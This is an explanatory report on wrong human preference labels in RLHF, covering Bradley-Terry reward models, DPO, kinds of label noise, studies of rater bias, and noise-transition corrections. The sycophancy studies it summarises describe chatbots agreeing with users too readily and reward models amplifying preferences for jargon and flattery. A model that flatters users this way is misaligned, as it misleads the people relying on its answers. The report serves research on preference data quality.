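# Noise-cleaning methods and systematic errors in human preference labels

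## What is a wrong preference label, and when is the error systematic?

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. That record is a preference label, and training on many of these labels teaches a model which kinds of answer to give. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

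Some preference labels are wrong because raters hurry, misread, lack the knowledge to check a claim, or fall for a confident tone. Noise-cleaning methods are machine learning methods for training on data with wrong labels. Researchers built most of them for classification tasks, such as sorting pictures. Each method relies on an assumption about how the errors arise, so whether it can recover what people prefer depends on what kind of error raters make.

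### From a comparison to a trained model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a recent public example of how preference labels are collected. The team gathered labels on more than 40,000 pairs of answers for NVIDIA. Three to five raters judged each pair independently. Each rater chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Raters could not choose a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. For each pair, the team then averaged the three ratings that agreed most, or discarded the pair if even those were too far apart. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers commonly reduce such scales to a record of which answer was preferred when they train reward models.

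The usual next step is to train a reward model, a model that gives every answer a score. It needs a rule connecting scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which for each label is −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. A label that favours A then has a loss of 0.31 and pushes the scores apart, while a label that favours B has a loss of 1.31 and pushes them together much more strongly. If 73 of 100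 labels favour A, the two effects balance at a gap of about 1. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated feedback process.

After training the reward model, developers use its scores to train the chatbot, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the reward model. It relies on an exact solution to the penalised training problem: the best chatbot multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Rearranging this solution gives the score implied by any trained chatbot. The score is β times the logarithm of how many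 times more likely the answer is under the trained chatbot than under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels when they are compared. DPO puts these implied scores straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, so a wrong label does harm through the same formula as it does with a reward model. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that has raised the log-probability of A by 6 and lowered that of B by 4 has an implied score gap of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The predicted chance that A is preferred is again 73%, and the loss is again 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B.

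### What a label can be wrong about

In this report, a preference label is wrong if it differs from the true preference, which is the judgment a rater would give with enough time, knowledge and care. The economist Harsanyi made this distinction in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, where he separated people's actual preferences from their informed preferences, the ones they would hold if they had all the relevant information.

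Disagreement alone does not prove error under this definition. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, picture labelling as two stages. First the rater forms a judgment, which follows the Bradley-Terry model. Then something external, a distraction for instance, reverses the record with probability ε, the flip rate. If a share p of careful raters would prefer A, the share of labels favouring A is

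(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

On the pair above, 27 in 100 careful raters prefer B, and their labels are not mistakes. Only the second stage produces wrong labels, but both stages can produce the same split. Labels split evenly when careful raters would split evenly, and also when every rater guesses, whatever the value of p.

A more radical objection is that for some questions no settled preference exists to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they held no opinion on, or built an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. The researchers searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100, for raters who had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such repeats, the two scores differed by at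 least 15 points. One rater scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. Of the 44 inconsistent cases with identical text, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 as constructed preferences. As an example of a constructed preference, one rater scored a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model at 87 and at 54. The reply can reasonably be read as balanced or as evasive.

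Those 44 cases entered the analysis because they were inconsistent, so they are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. They are also scores for single answers. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task, and that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences. They disagree with the noise-cleaning tradition about how to treat the remaining labels. They concede that a richer noise model could fit the inconsistencies, but object that it would put a label that carries no information on the same scale as one that is informative once the framing is fixed.

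An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of gaps in a person's preferences. Some would close in exactly one way if the person learned more or thought longer. Others could close in several ways, and nothing about the person settles which. Noise cleaning has a true label to recover only in the first case. In the second, a flip rate is meaningless because there is no true label for the recorded one to differ from. A rater who cannot tell which of two tax answers is correct belongs to the first case, while the celebrity question looks more like the second.

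### Four kinds of error

The simplest assumption is uniform noise, where every pair's true preference has the same probability of being flipped. A rater whose finger sometimes slips on the mouse makes errors of this kind. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds its method on this assumption, with a flip probability ε below one half.

Under class-conditional noise, the error rate depends only on the true label. Office workers sorting their email might label 20% of spam as genuine but only 1% of genuine mail as spam. If those rates hold for every message of each type, a transition matrix fully describes the errors by listing the probability of each assigned label given the true one. A standard survey, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), found that most existing algorithms dealt with this kind of noise or its uniform special case.

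With input-dependent noise, the flip rate varies with the content and is written ε(x) for a pair x. The standard example, also used in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), is a doctor who misreads a faint shadow on a medical image more often than a clean break. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar contrast for chatbot answers. In one pair, the user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM, and one answer moves it to 2 PM. Hardly any rater gets that wrong. In the other pair, one answer offers practical steps and the other offers sympathy, and labels may differ from the true preference much more often.

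Shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction on the same kind of pair. Guests at a wine tasting who can see the price tags will tend to rate the expensive wine higher, and so will a second group of guests. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models each rater as acting on the true score plus a personal bonus for answers with some attribute, such as length. The bonus is the average across all raters plus the rater's own deviation from it.

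The earlier pair illustrates the effect of the common part. A is truly better by 1, so 73% of unbiased raters choose it. If every rater adds a bonus of 1.5 to the longer answer, the perceived gap becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when B is longer, and only 38% choose A. When A is longer, the gap is 2.5, and 92% choose it. In a dataset where the two cases are equally common, raters still choose the better answer 65% of the time, the same rate that uniform noise with a flip rate of about 17% would produce.

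| | Better answer is shorter | Better answer is longer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Uniform noise, ε ≈ 0.17 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Shared length bias of 1.5 | 38% | 92% | 65% |

*Share of labels that favour the better answer.*

The overall error rate is thus a poor guide to whether the errors are systematic. This matters because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, not score them exactly, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) points out. In this example, uniform noise shrinks the fitted gap between A and B from 1 to about 0.6, but A still ranks higher. The length bias makes B rank higher when B is longer, because only 38% of the labels in those cases favour A.

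### Three things that "systematic" can mean

People call an error systematic for at least three reasons: its rate depends on the input, it has a direction, or raters share it. These properties don't always occur together. Every wrong label favours the worse answer in its pair, so "direction" here means that the errors lean toward some recognisable feature across many pairs, such as length or a confident tone.

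| Error | Rate varies with the content? | Leans toward a feature? | Most raters share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slipped click | No | No | No |
| A tired rater guesses on hard pairs | Yes | No | No |
| One rater marks down bullet points | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most raters favour the answer shown second | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most raters favour the more confident answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tired raters' errors are not systematic, but they are the easiest to misclassify because they cluster on difficult pairs. That makes them input-dependent, and a hundred tired raters may well find the same pairs difficult. When they guess, though, their guesses favour no type of answer. Raters who mistake confidence for accuracy also err mostly on the pairs they cannot check. Their errors are systematic because they favour the more confident answer.

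A rater who hates bullet points is a different case, which *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) covers with labeler-dependent noise. In this model, each labeler has a separate error process. Ordinary input-dependent noise is the special case in which all labelers share one process. If another rater loves bullet points, the two raters' errors roughly cancel in the pooled data.

Fatigue may also bias labels in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may reward different answers than they would when rested. If the effects of strain scatter around the stable preference, independently from rater to rater, they act as extra noise and average out as labels accumulate. If strain pushes most raters the same way, the bias remains however many labels are collected, even when the raters have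 no contact and their states are independent. Correlation between raters, for instance because they all work the same bad shift, is a further problem because it leaves fewer independent judgments than the number of labels suggests. The distinction between scattered and shared effects applies to any cause of error, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer their claim about strain as a hypothesis to test and have no measurements showing that strain shifts preference labels.

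### Why preference data are unusual

In most labelled data, the classes are meaningful categories, such as spam and genuine mail, or cats and dogs. A comparison also has two possible labels, "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", but which answer comes first is arbitrary, and this matters for class-conditional noise.

A rater records "second" with probability μ when the first answer is truly better, and "first" with probability ν when the second is. Swapping the answers on the screen turns a pair whose first answer is better into one whose second answer is better, without changing the content. If raters respond only to content, they make the same mistakes after the swap, and mistakes that counted toward μ now count toward ν. If the order is also assigned at random, the two rates must be equal. The class-conditional noise is then uniform, and the transition matrix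 has one free number, the flip rate ε, instead of the two it had in the spam example.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is different because good and bad are real classes there. Pan and colleagues, who study this kind of feedback, therefore use separate error rates for good answers that users mark down and bad answers that users mark up.

The exception for comparisons is a rater who favours a position on the screen. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that the second answer won 41.6% of their pairs and the first won 36.5%, with the rest averaging out to no preference. They offer two explanations: stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often, or raters may have been more impressed by the answer they read last. Showing raters the same pair in both orders can distinguish between these explanations, which the counts alone cannot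 do. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) reports a human experiment of that design, with 15 pairs per instruction and the same 15 reversed. In the larger HelpSteer3 collection, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so there was little overall lean toward either side.

So for comparisons, the usual middle category between uniform and input-dependent noise nearly disappears. In the email example, a two-by-two table could capture a directional error because the error ran from one class to the other. A preference for long or confident answers favors one kind of content over another, which a table with the classes "first" and "second" cannot record. Redefining the classes as "the longer answer is better" and "the shorter answer is better" would make length bias appear as two unequal flip rates, but this requires already suspecting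 that length matters.

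## How much of the error in human preference labels is systematic?

No one has measured how much of the error in human preference labels is systematic. Doing so would take repeated labels, several raters and an expert recheck on the same pairs, and each study so far has supplied only part of that. The studies do show that labels favor certain features of an answer, by amounts ranging from a point or two to nearly 50 percentage points. In at least one case, when raters judge factual accuracy, this tendency is plainly a mistake. Random error also looks substantial, since one small retest is consistent with roughly one label in five being a random mistake.

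### The first measurements

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied why chatbots agree with users too readily, a habit called sycophancy. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of unseen pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of being chosen, although truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

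With a modest lean of six points, an answer that would otherwise win half the time wins 56% of the time. That corresponds to a bonus of about 0.24 on the Bradley-Terry scale, compared with 1.5 in the invented length example above.

The regression cannot show that the lean toward agreement is an error, because the user is sometimes right. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they knew the correct answer. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, produced one answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters had not voiced the misconceptions themselves, but some may have shared them, and others may have found the false answer more convincing. The researchers had selected for convincing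 answers by using the agreeing answer that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples. The test therefore shows how skilled persuasion can affect raters who can't look things up, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary pairs include such persuasive false answers.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) identified raters' errors more directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had chatbots write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers then rechecked a sample of 300 themselves.

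| Instruction to the chatbot | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

*Figures from Hosking and colleagues, leaving out answers that refused the request.*

Crowdworkers missed many errors in every row and, more importantly, misjudged which kind of answer had more of them. The researchers found about twice as many faulty answers among the authoritative ones as among the cautious ones, whereas the crowdworkers found more than three times as many among the cautious ones. Carelessness alone would have made crowdworkers miss errors at a similar rate in every row, which would have preserved the order. The instructions also told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have judged the answers correctly. This is the clearest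 evidence so far that raters depart in a consistent direction from what they would conclude with more care.

The researchers knew their hypothesis when they did the recheck, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Also, the crowdworkers were marking errors, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers. However, overall quality scores from other raters did rise with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and in a companion experiment a factual error lowered them much less than a refusal did. The same blind spot therefore probably affects preference labels, though the correlation alone can't rule out that better answers simply sound more assured.

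### How much of the lean is deserved?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the sycophancy result in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. They applied it to hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena (a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment (comparisons by annotators in five countries).

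| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues; gaps in percentage points. In the remaining pairs the two answers agreed with the user equally.*

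Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference for agreement occurs on valid claims, where agreeing is often right, so the hh-rlhf regression is weaker evidence that raters reward flattery. The concern remains, because Arena voters also strongly preferred agreement on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader had classed as invalid.

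Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way on the same type of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how each team collected its labels. A visitor to a ranking site may pick whichever answer they like, while an annotator in a study of values may weigh the answers more deliberately. If so, any figure for "human raters" applies only to a given group doing a given task.

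All of these studies chose their features in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learned the features from the data. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses its input as a few nameable features, on the differences between paired answers in seven datasets. Then they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning at equal length. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised that chance by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31, often in pairs where the other answer was toxic. In hh-rlhf, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14 points, which fits how the crowdworkers treated cautious answers.

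Several effects reverse direction between datasets. For example, flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in hh-rlhf. Looking for bias by counting features can also make good judgment look like prejudice. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, even though three quarters of the annotators place themselves at the political centre or left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was not relevant to the prompts, so the raters were apparently marking down irrelevant material.

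### A biased model does not prove biased raters

Reward models learn from raters' labels, but their preferences may not match the raters' own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and human raters on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues began with 2,500 training pairs from Skywork, a merged dataset whose labels come from mixed sources. When only one of the two answers used a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. These rates don't show the effect of the feature alone, because an answer full of technical terms may also be better informed. To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had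 therefore been rewritten by the model and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on Skywork scored the same kind of pair.

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a response having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for the human raters and +0.36 for the reward models. The models disagreed with the raters' majority on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Unlike the other features, lists were liked by the raters too.

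Jargon is the clearest example of how a model can evidently turn a weak and possibly harmless correlation into a bias that people share much less. The training labels favoured jargon slightly and the reward models favoured it heavily, yet people who saw it in isolation liked it less than the training labels would suggest. This does not rule out bias in the original raters, because the people in this experiment did not produce the Skywork labels. For most features, they judged at most three pairs per study and had to justify each choice in writing, which encourages more care than production labelling does.

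In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied the labels that a reward model fails to learn. They compared a small reward model with a successor that had also trained on hh-rlhf, which holds 160,800 pairs. Training raised agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%. In the other 26% of pairs, the successor preferred the rejected answer, which the researchers call alignment resistance. In 8% of all pairs, it disagreed with a label that its predecessor had matched. The researchers also asked GPT-4 which answer was more helpful or harmless. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models matched, but on only 34% of the pairs that neither matched. Resistance was also more likely when the chosen answer had undesirable features, such as breaching someone's privacy. Revel and colleagues conclude that noisy or ambiguous labels are partly responsible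 for the resistance.

That conclusion is plausible, but 26% is not an estimate of the error rate. On the pair described earlier, where 27 in 100 careful raters prefer B, a perfect reward model would disagree with 27% of the labels even though none of them would be mistakes. Agreement between GPT-4 and the reward model is also weak evidence, because language models may share biases that people don't have. In the experiment on isolated features, chatbot judges picked the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

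The audit framework that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose for strained raters has the same difficulty. It contains five testable predictions, effect-size thresholds and a plan for a pilot study, but has not yet produced any data on raters. The pilot would search public chatbots' output for a style of intense emotional validation that strained raters might reward. Even if it found that style, the raters' state would remain unobserved, because datasets usually lack any record of workload, breaks or earlier tasks, and do not reliably identify the rater. Existing evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and much less from people who compare answers.

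### Separating random error from shared error

The most direct way to isolate random error is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, in which participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 73.9% when the first judgment had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

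These figures translate into a flip rate under one strong assumption, that each person has a fixed preference and every change of mind is a slip. The two records then match if neither is flipped or both are:

(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.68, which gives ε = 0.20.

The same calculation gives flip rates of 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones, so random error is evidently concentrated on close calls. At a flip rate of 20%, two raters with identical tastes would disagree on 32% of pairs, so random error can explain a good deal of disagreement without bias or differing values. However, the sample has only 75 comparisons, which are compatible with a flip rate anywhere from about 12% to 31%. The estimate may also be too high, because a second answer of "about the same" counted as a mismatch.

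A retest can't detect a shared bias. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will pick it again three days later and look perfectly reliable.

High agreement between raters does not rule out systematic error either, because raters can agree that a text is fine when none of them has checked it. Hosking and colleagues collected five duplicate annotations for 200 pairs of answers and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, which they consider good. Yet on ordinary answers in the later experiment, crowdworkers reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did.

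A shared bias can even raise agreement. In the example from the previous section, answer A is truly better by 1 point, and two unbiased raters make the same choice 61% of the time. Uniform noise that flips about 17% of labels cuts that to 55%. If every rater instead gives the longer answer a bonus of 1.5 points, agreement rises to 69%, averaged over pairs where the better answer is shorter and pairs where it is longer. Both kinds of error leave 65% of labels in favour of the better answer, so a developer who judged the two datasets by rater agreement would prefer the biased one even though its labels are no more accurate.

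Ghafouri and colleagues looked for systematic error in raters who contradict themselves. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. On equivalent pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of raters rated harm about 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. If the inconsistency were only noise, these raters should be no stricter or more lenient than anyone else. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

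The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but no expert judged the prompts, so we don't know whether the flips were corrections. The scale may also produce part of the pattern. Strict raters who put most prompts near 100 have less room to be inconsistent than lenient raters who use the middle of the scale, so filtering for consistency could partly amount to filtering for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics and ideology explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is evidence against a simple explanation based on differing values. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their data are ratings of single prompts, so the 18.6% does not carry over to comparisons of answers.

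Of these designs, only the expert recheck can expose both random and shared error, provided the expert does not have the same bias. It is also the most expensive, and it works best where there is a fact to check.

### Disagreement that is not error

Some disagreement between raters is not error, so counting all of it as error would overstate the amount of error in the labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in human preference datasets into ten categories and found that most cases came from factors such as underspecified requests or response style. If a user asks for travel advice without giving a budget, one rater may prefer the answer with hostels and another the answer with hotels. Neither rater has made a mistake, and a method that "corrects" either label would remove real information.

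Individual taste also shows up in single raters' labels. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, even though using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points in the pooled labels. When one of these annotators favours paragraphs, the label is correct for that person even though it looks like an outlier in the pooled data.

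The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation. According to the survey, groups of people may read the same ambiguous text in consistently different ways. This variation is systematic, but it isn't error. The way the task is set up can also change which answer people prefer, even if nobody makes a mistake. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes pairs for which people favoured one answer when they scored each separately and the other when they ranked the two side by side. Those who scored mostly explained what was good about each answer, while those who ranked pointed to differences, for instance that one answer was "a bit unnatural".

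Systematic error is hard to identify when most raters share a taste. Raters on Chatbot Arena favour lists, and so did the people who judged lists in isolation. This is a preference that a reward model should learn if they would still favour lists after careful reading, but a shared bias if they mistake a tidy layout for careful thought. The labels would be identical in both cases. Researchers can check factual errors against an encyclopedia, but for layout the obvious test is to have the same raters judge the same pairs again with more time and help, which none of these studies did.

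## How does a noise-transition model correct for wrong labels?

A noise-transition model corrects for wrong labels using only the error rates, without identifying which labels are wrong. Similarly, a pollster who knows that one voter in five misread the ballot can correct the total without knowing which voters did.

The error rates go into a transition matrix, with a row for each true label and a column for each recorded one. For comparisons with a flip rate of 0.2, the matrix is:

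| | Recorded: A is better | Recorded: B is better |
|---|---|---|
| True: A is better | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True: B is better | 0.2 | 0.8 |

As explained earlier, the two error rates are normally equal for comparisons, so the single number ε fills in the whole table.

### Working backwards from the recorded share

Take a pair for which 90% of careful raters prefer A, so p = 0.9. Out of 1,000 labels, 900 would favour A without errors, and 720 of those survive the flips. Another 20 come from the 100 labels that should have favoured B. The recorded share for A is therefore

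q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

Collecting the terms in p gives q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which a developer can solve for the true share:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90.

Uniform flips shrink the score gap without changing the winner, as long as ε is below one half. In this example, the true share corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 2.20, while the recorded share corresponds to a gap of 1.05. The correction therefore matters most to a developer who trains a chatbot on the scores, because the chatbot's probabilities depend exponentially on those scores.

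Unequal error rates can also change which label is more likely. In the earlier email example, office workers marked 20% of spam as genuine and 1% of genuine mail as spam. Most workers would label a message spam only if it had more than about a 62% chance of being spam, so a filter trained on their labels would let too much spam through. If μ is the share of spam marked genuine and ν is the share of genuine mail marked spam, the correction becomes p = (q − ν) / (1 − μ − ν), where q is the probability that a message is labeled spam and p is the probability that it is spam.

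Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies sampling error. The table shows this effect when a developer collects 100 labels on the pair with p = 0.9 and knows ε exactly.

| Flip rate ε | Expected recorded share q | Factor 1/(1 − 2ε) | Standard error of the recovered p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 5 | 0.25 |

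At a flip rate of 0.4, the estimate could easily come out at 0.65 instead of 0.9. At a flip rate of 0.5, every pair has a recorded share of 50%, so the true share can't be recovered. A wrong value of ε also distorts the estimate. If the developer assumes 0.1 when the true rate is 0.2, the formula returns 0.8 instead of 0.9. If they assume 0.3, it returns 1.1, which is not a valid probability.

### Building the correction into the loss

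Most preference datasets have only a few labels per pair, so nobody can measure q well for each one. The usual solution is to correct the loss, which lets the model pool evidence across pairs. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to do this for two classes with known error rates. When the rates are equal, their formula is

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

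The formula comes from requiring the corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, to equal the loss on the true label. This gives one equation for each of the two possible true labels, and together they determine the two corrected loss values.

Suppose a reward model scores A one point above B, so the ordinary loss is again 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If A is truly better, 80% of labels favour A and 20% favour B, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

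This property, called unbiasedness, holds whatever the model currently predicts. But it holds only on average, and a finite dataset can deviate from the average. Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, but the bound loosens as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1. In one test on artificial data, they corrupted 40% of the labels, and their methods still classified over 88% of examples correctly.

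*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to neural networks and any number of classes. Its backward correction multiplies the list of losses, one per class, by the inverse of the transition matrix. For two classes, this reduces to the formula above. The corrected loss can be negative, as in the example. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) leaves backward correction out of its main analysis because a loss with no lower limit can make training collapse.

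Forward correction avoids the inverse. The model predicts the true preference, the matrix converts that into a prediction of the recorded label, and the ordinary loss compares this second prediction with the label. If P is the model's probability that the recorded winner is truly better, then

forward loss = −log[(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)].

In the running example, a model that gives A a 90% chance of being better predicts that 74% of labels will favour A. That matches the data, so training leaves the 90% unchanged. Patrini and colleagues prove that the best model under the forward loss is also the best model for clean labels. This guarantee is weaker than unbiasedness because it covers only the endpoint of training. But the loss on each label stays between 0.22 and 1.61 when ε is 0.2, so no single wrong label can dominate training.

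In experiments by Patrini and colleagues, forward correction usually did better. One test used handwritten digits and changed the labels of easily confused ones, such as from 2 to 7, with 60% probability. A model trained without correction classified 53% of test digits correctly. With the true matrix, accuracy rose to 93% for backward and 97% for forward correction. Most labels for the affected digits were wrong, so a known matrix can correct for errors even when they outnumber the correct labels. When they had to estimate the matrix from the noisy labels, accuracy fell to 67% for backward and 65% for forward correction.

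### Estimating the matrix from anchor points

Estimation is hard because many combinations of p and the flip rate produce the same recorded share. A share of 0.74 could come from p = 0.74 with no errors, p = 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.1, p = 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.2, or p = 1 (careful raters all agree) with a flip rate of 0.26. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the same ambiguity for any number of classes and resolves it by assuming that the data include clear prototypes of each class.

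Such a prototype is an anchor point, an example whose true class is certain. The earlier pair in which one answer moves an appointment to the wrong time is a good candidate. No careful rater would prefer that answer, so every label in its favour is an error. If 20% of labels favour it, ε is 0.2, and under uniform noise ε is the same for all pairs.

Patrini and colleagues find the anchor points automatically. They first train a network on the uncorrected labels and, for each class, pick the example with the highest predicted probability for that class. They assume that this example certainly belongs to the class and take the class's error rates from the network's predictions for it. Then they train again with the correction.

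The digit experiment shows how this can fail. In it, 60% of true 2s were labeled 7, but only 40% of true 7s were. The images most likely to have the label 7 were therefore 2s, and the procedure would treat them as perfect 7s. This probably explains much of the drop in accuracy. A shared length bias could cause a similar error, because labels agree most on pairs where the better answer is also longer. A flip rate estimated from those pairs would be too low for pairs where the better answer is shorter.

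*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) instead compares each example's label with the labels of its two nearest neighbours. If neighbours have the same true label and their labelling errors are independent, their labels work like repeated labels on one item. At a flip rate of 0.2, two of these labels agree 68% of the time, by the same calculation as in the three-day retest. As in the retest, a bias that affects both neighbours looks like reliable agreement.

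The anchor search depends on the network's predicted probability for a single example, and neural networks often get such probabilities wrong. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) use a group of examples instead. For each class, they train a model to select the examples most likely to have that class as their recorded label, subject to a minimum group size. They then count the recorded labels in the group, using data held out from the selector's training. If nearly everything in the group truly belongs to the class, the counts give the error rates.

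They prove that the error has two parts. One depends on how impure the group is, and the other shrinks with the square root of the group's size. A larger group reduces the second part but usually includes more doubtful examples. In their experiments, the minimum group size was one two-hundredth of the dataset. For 40,000 comparisons that would be 200 labels, enough to estimate a flip rate of 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.03 if the group were pure. On datasets of letters and digits, their method's error kept falling as they added data, while the anchor method's error levelled off.

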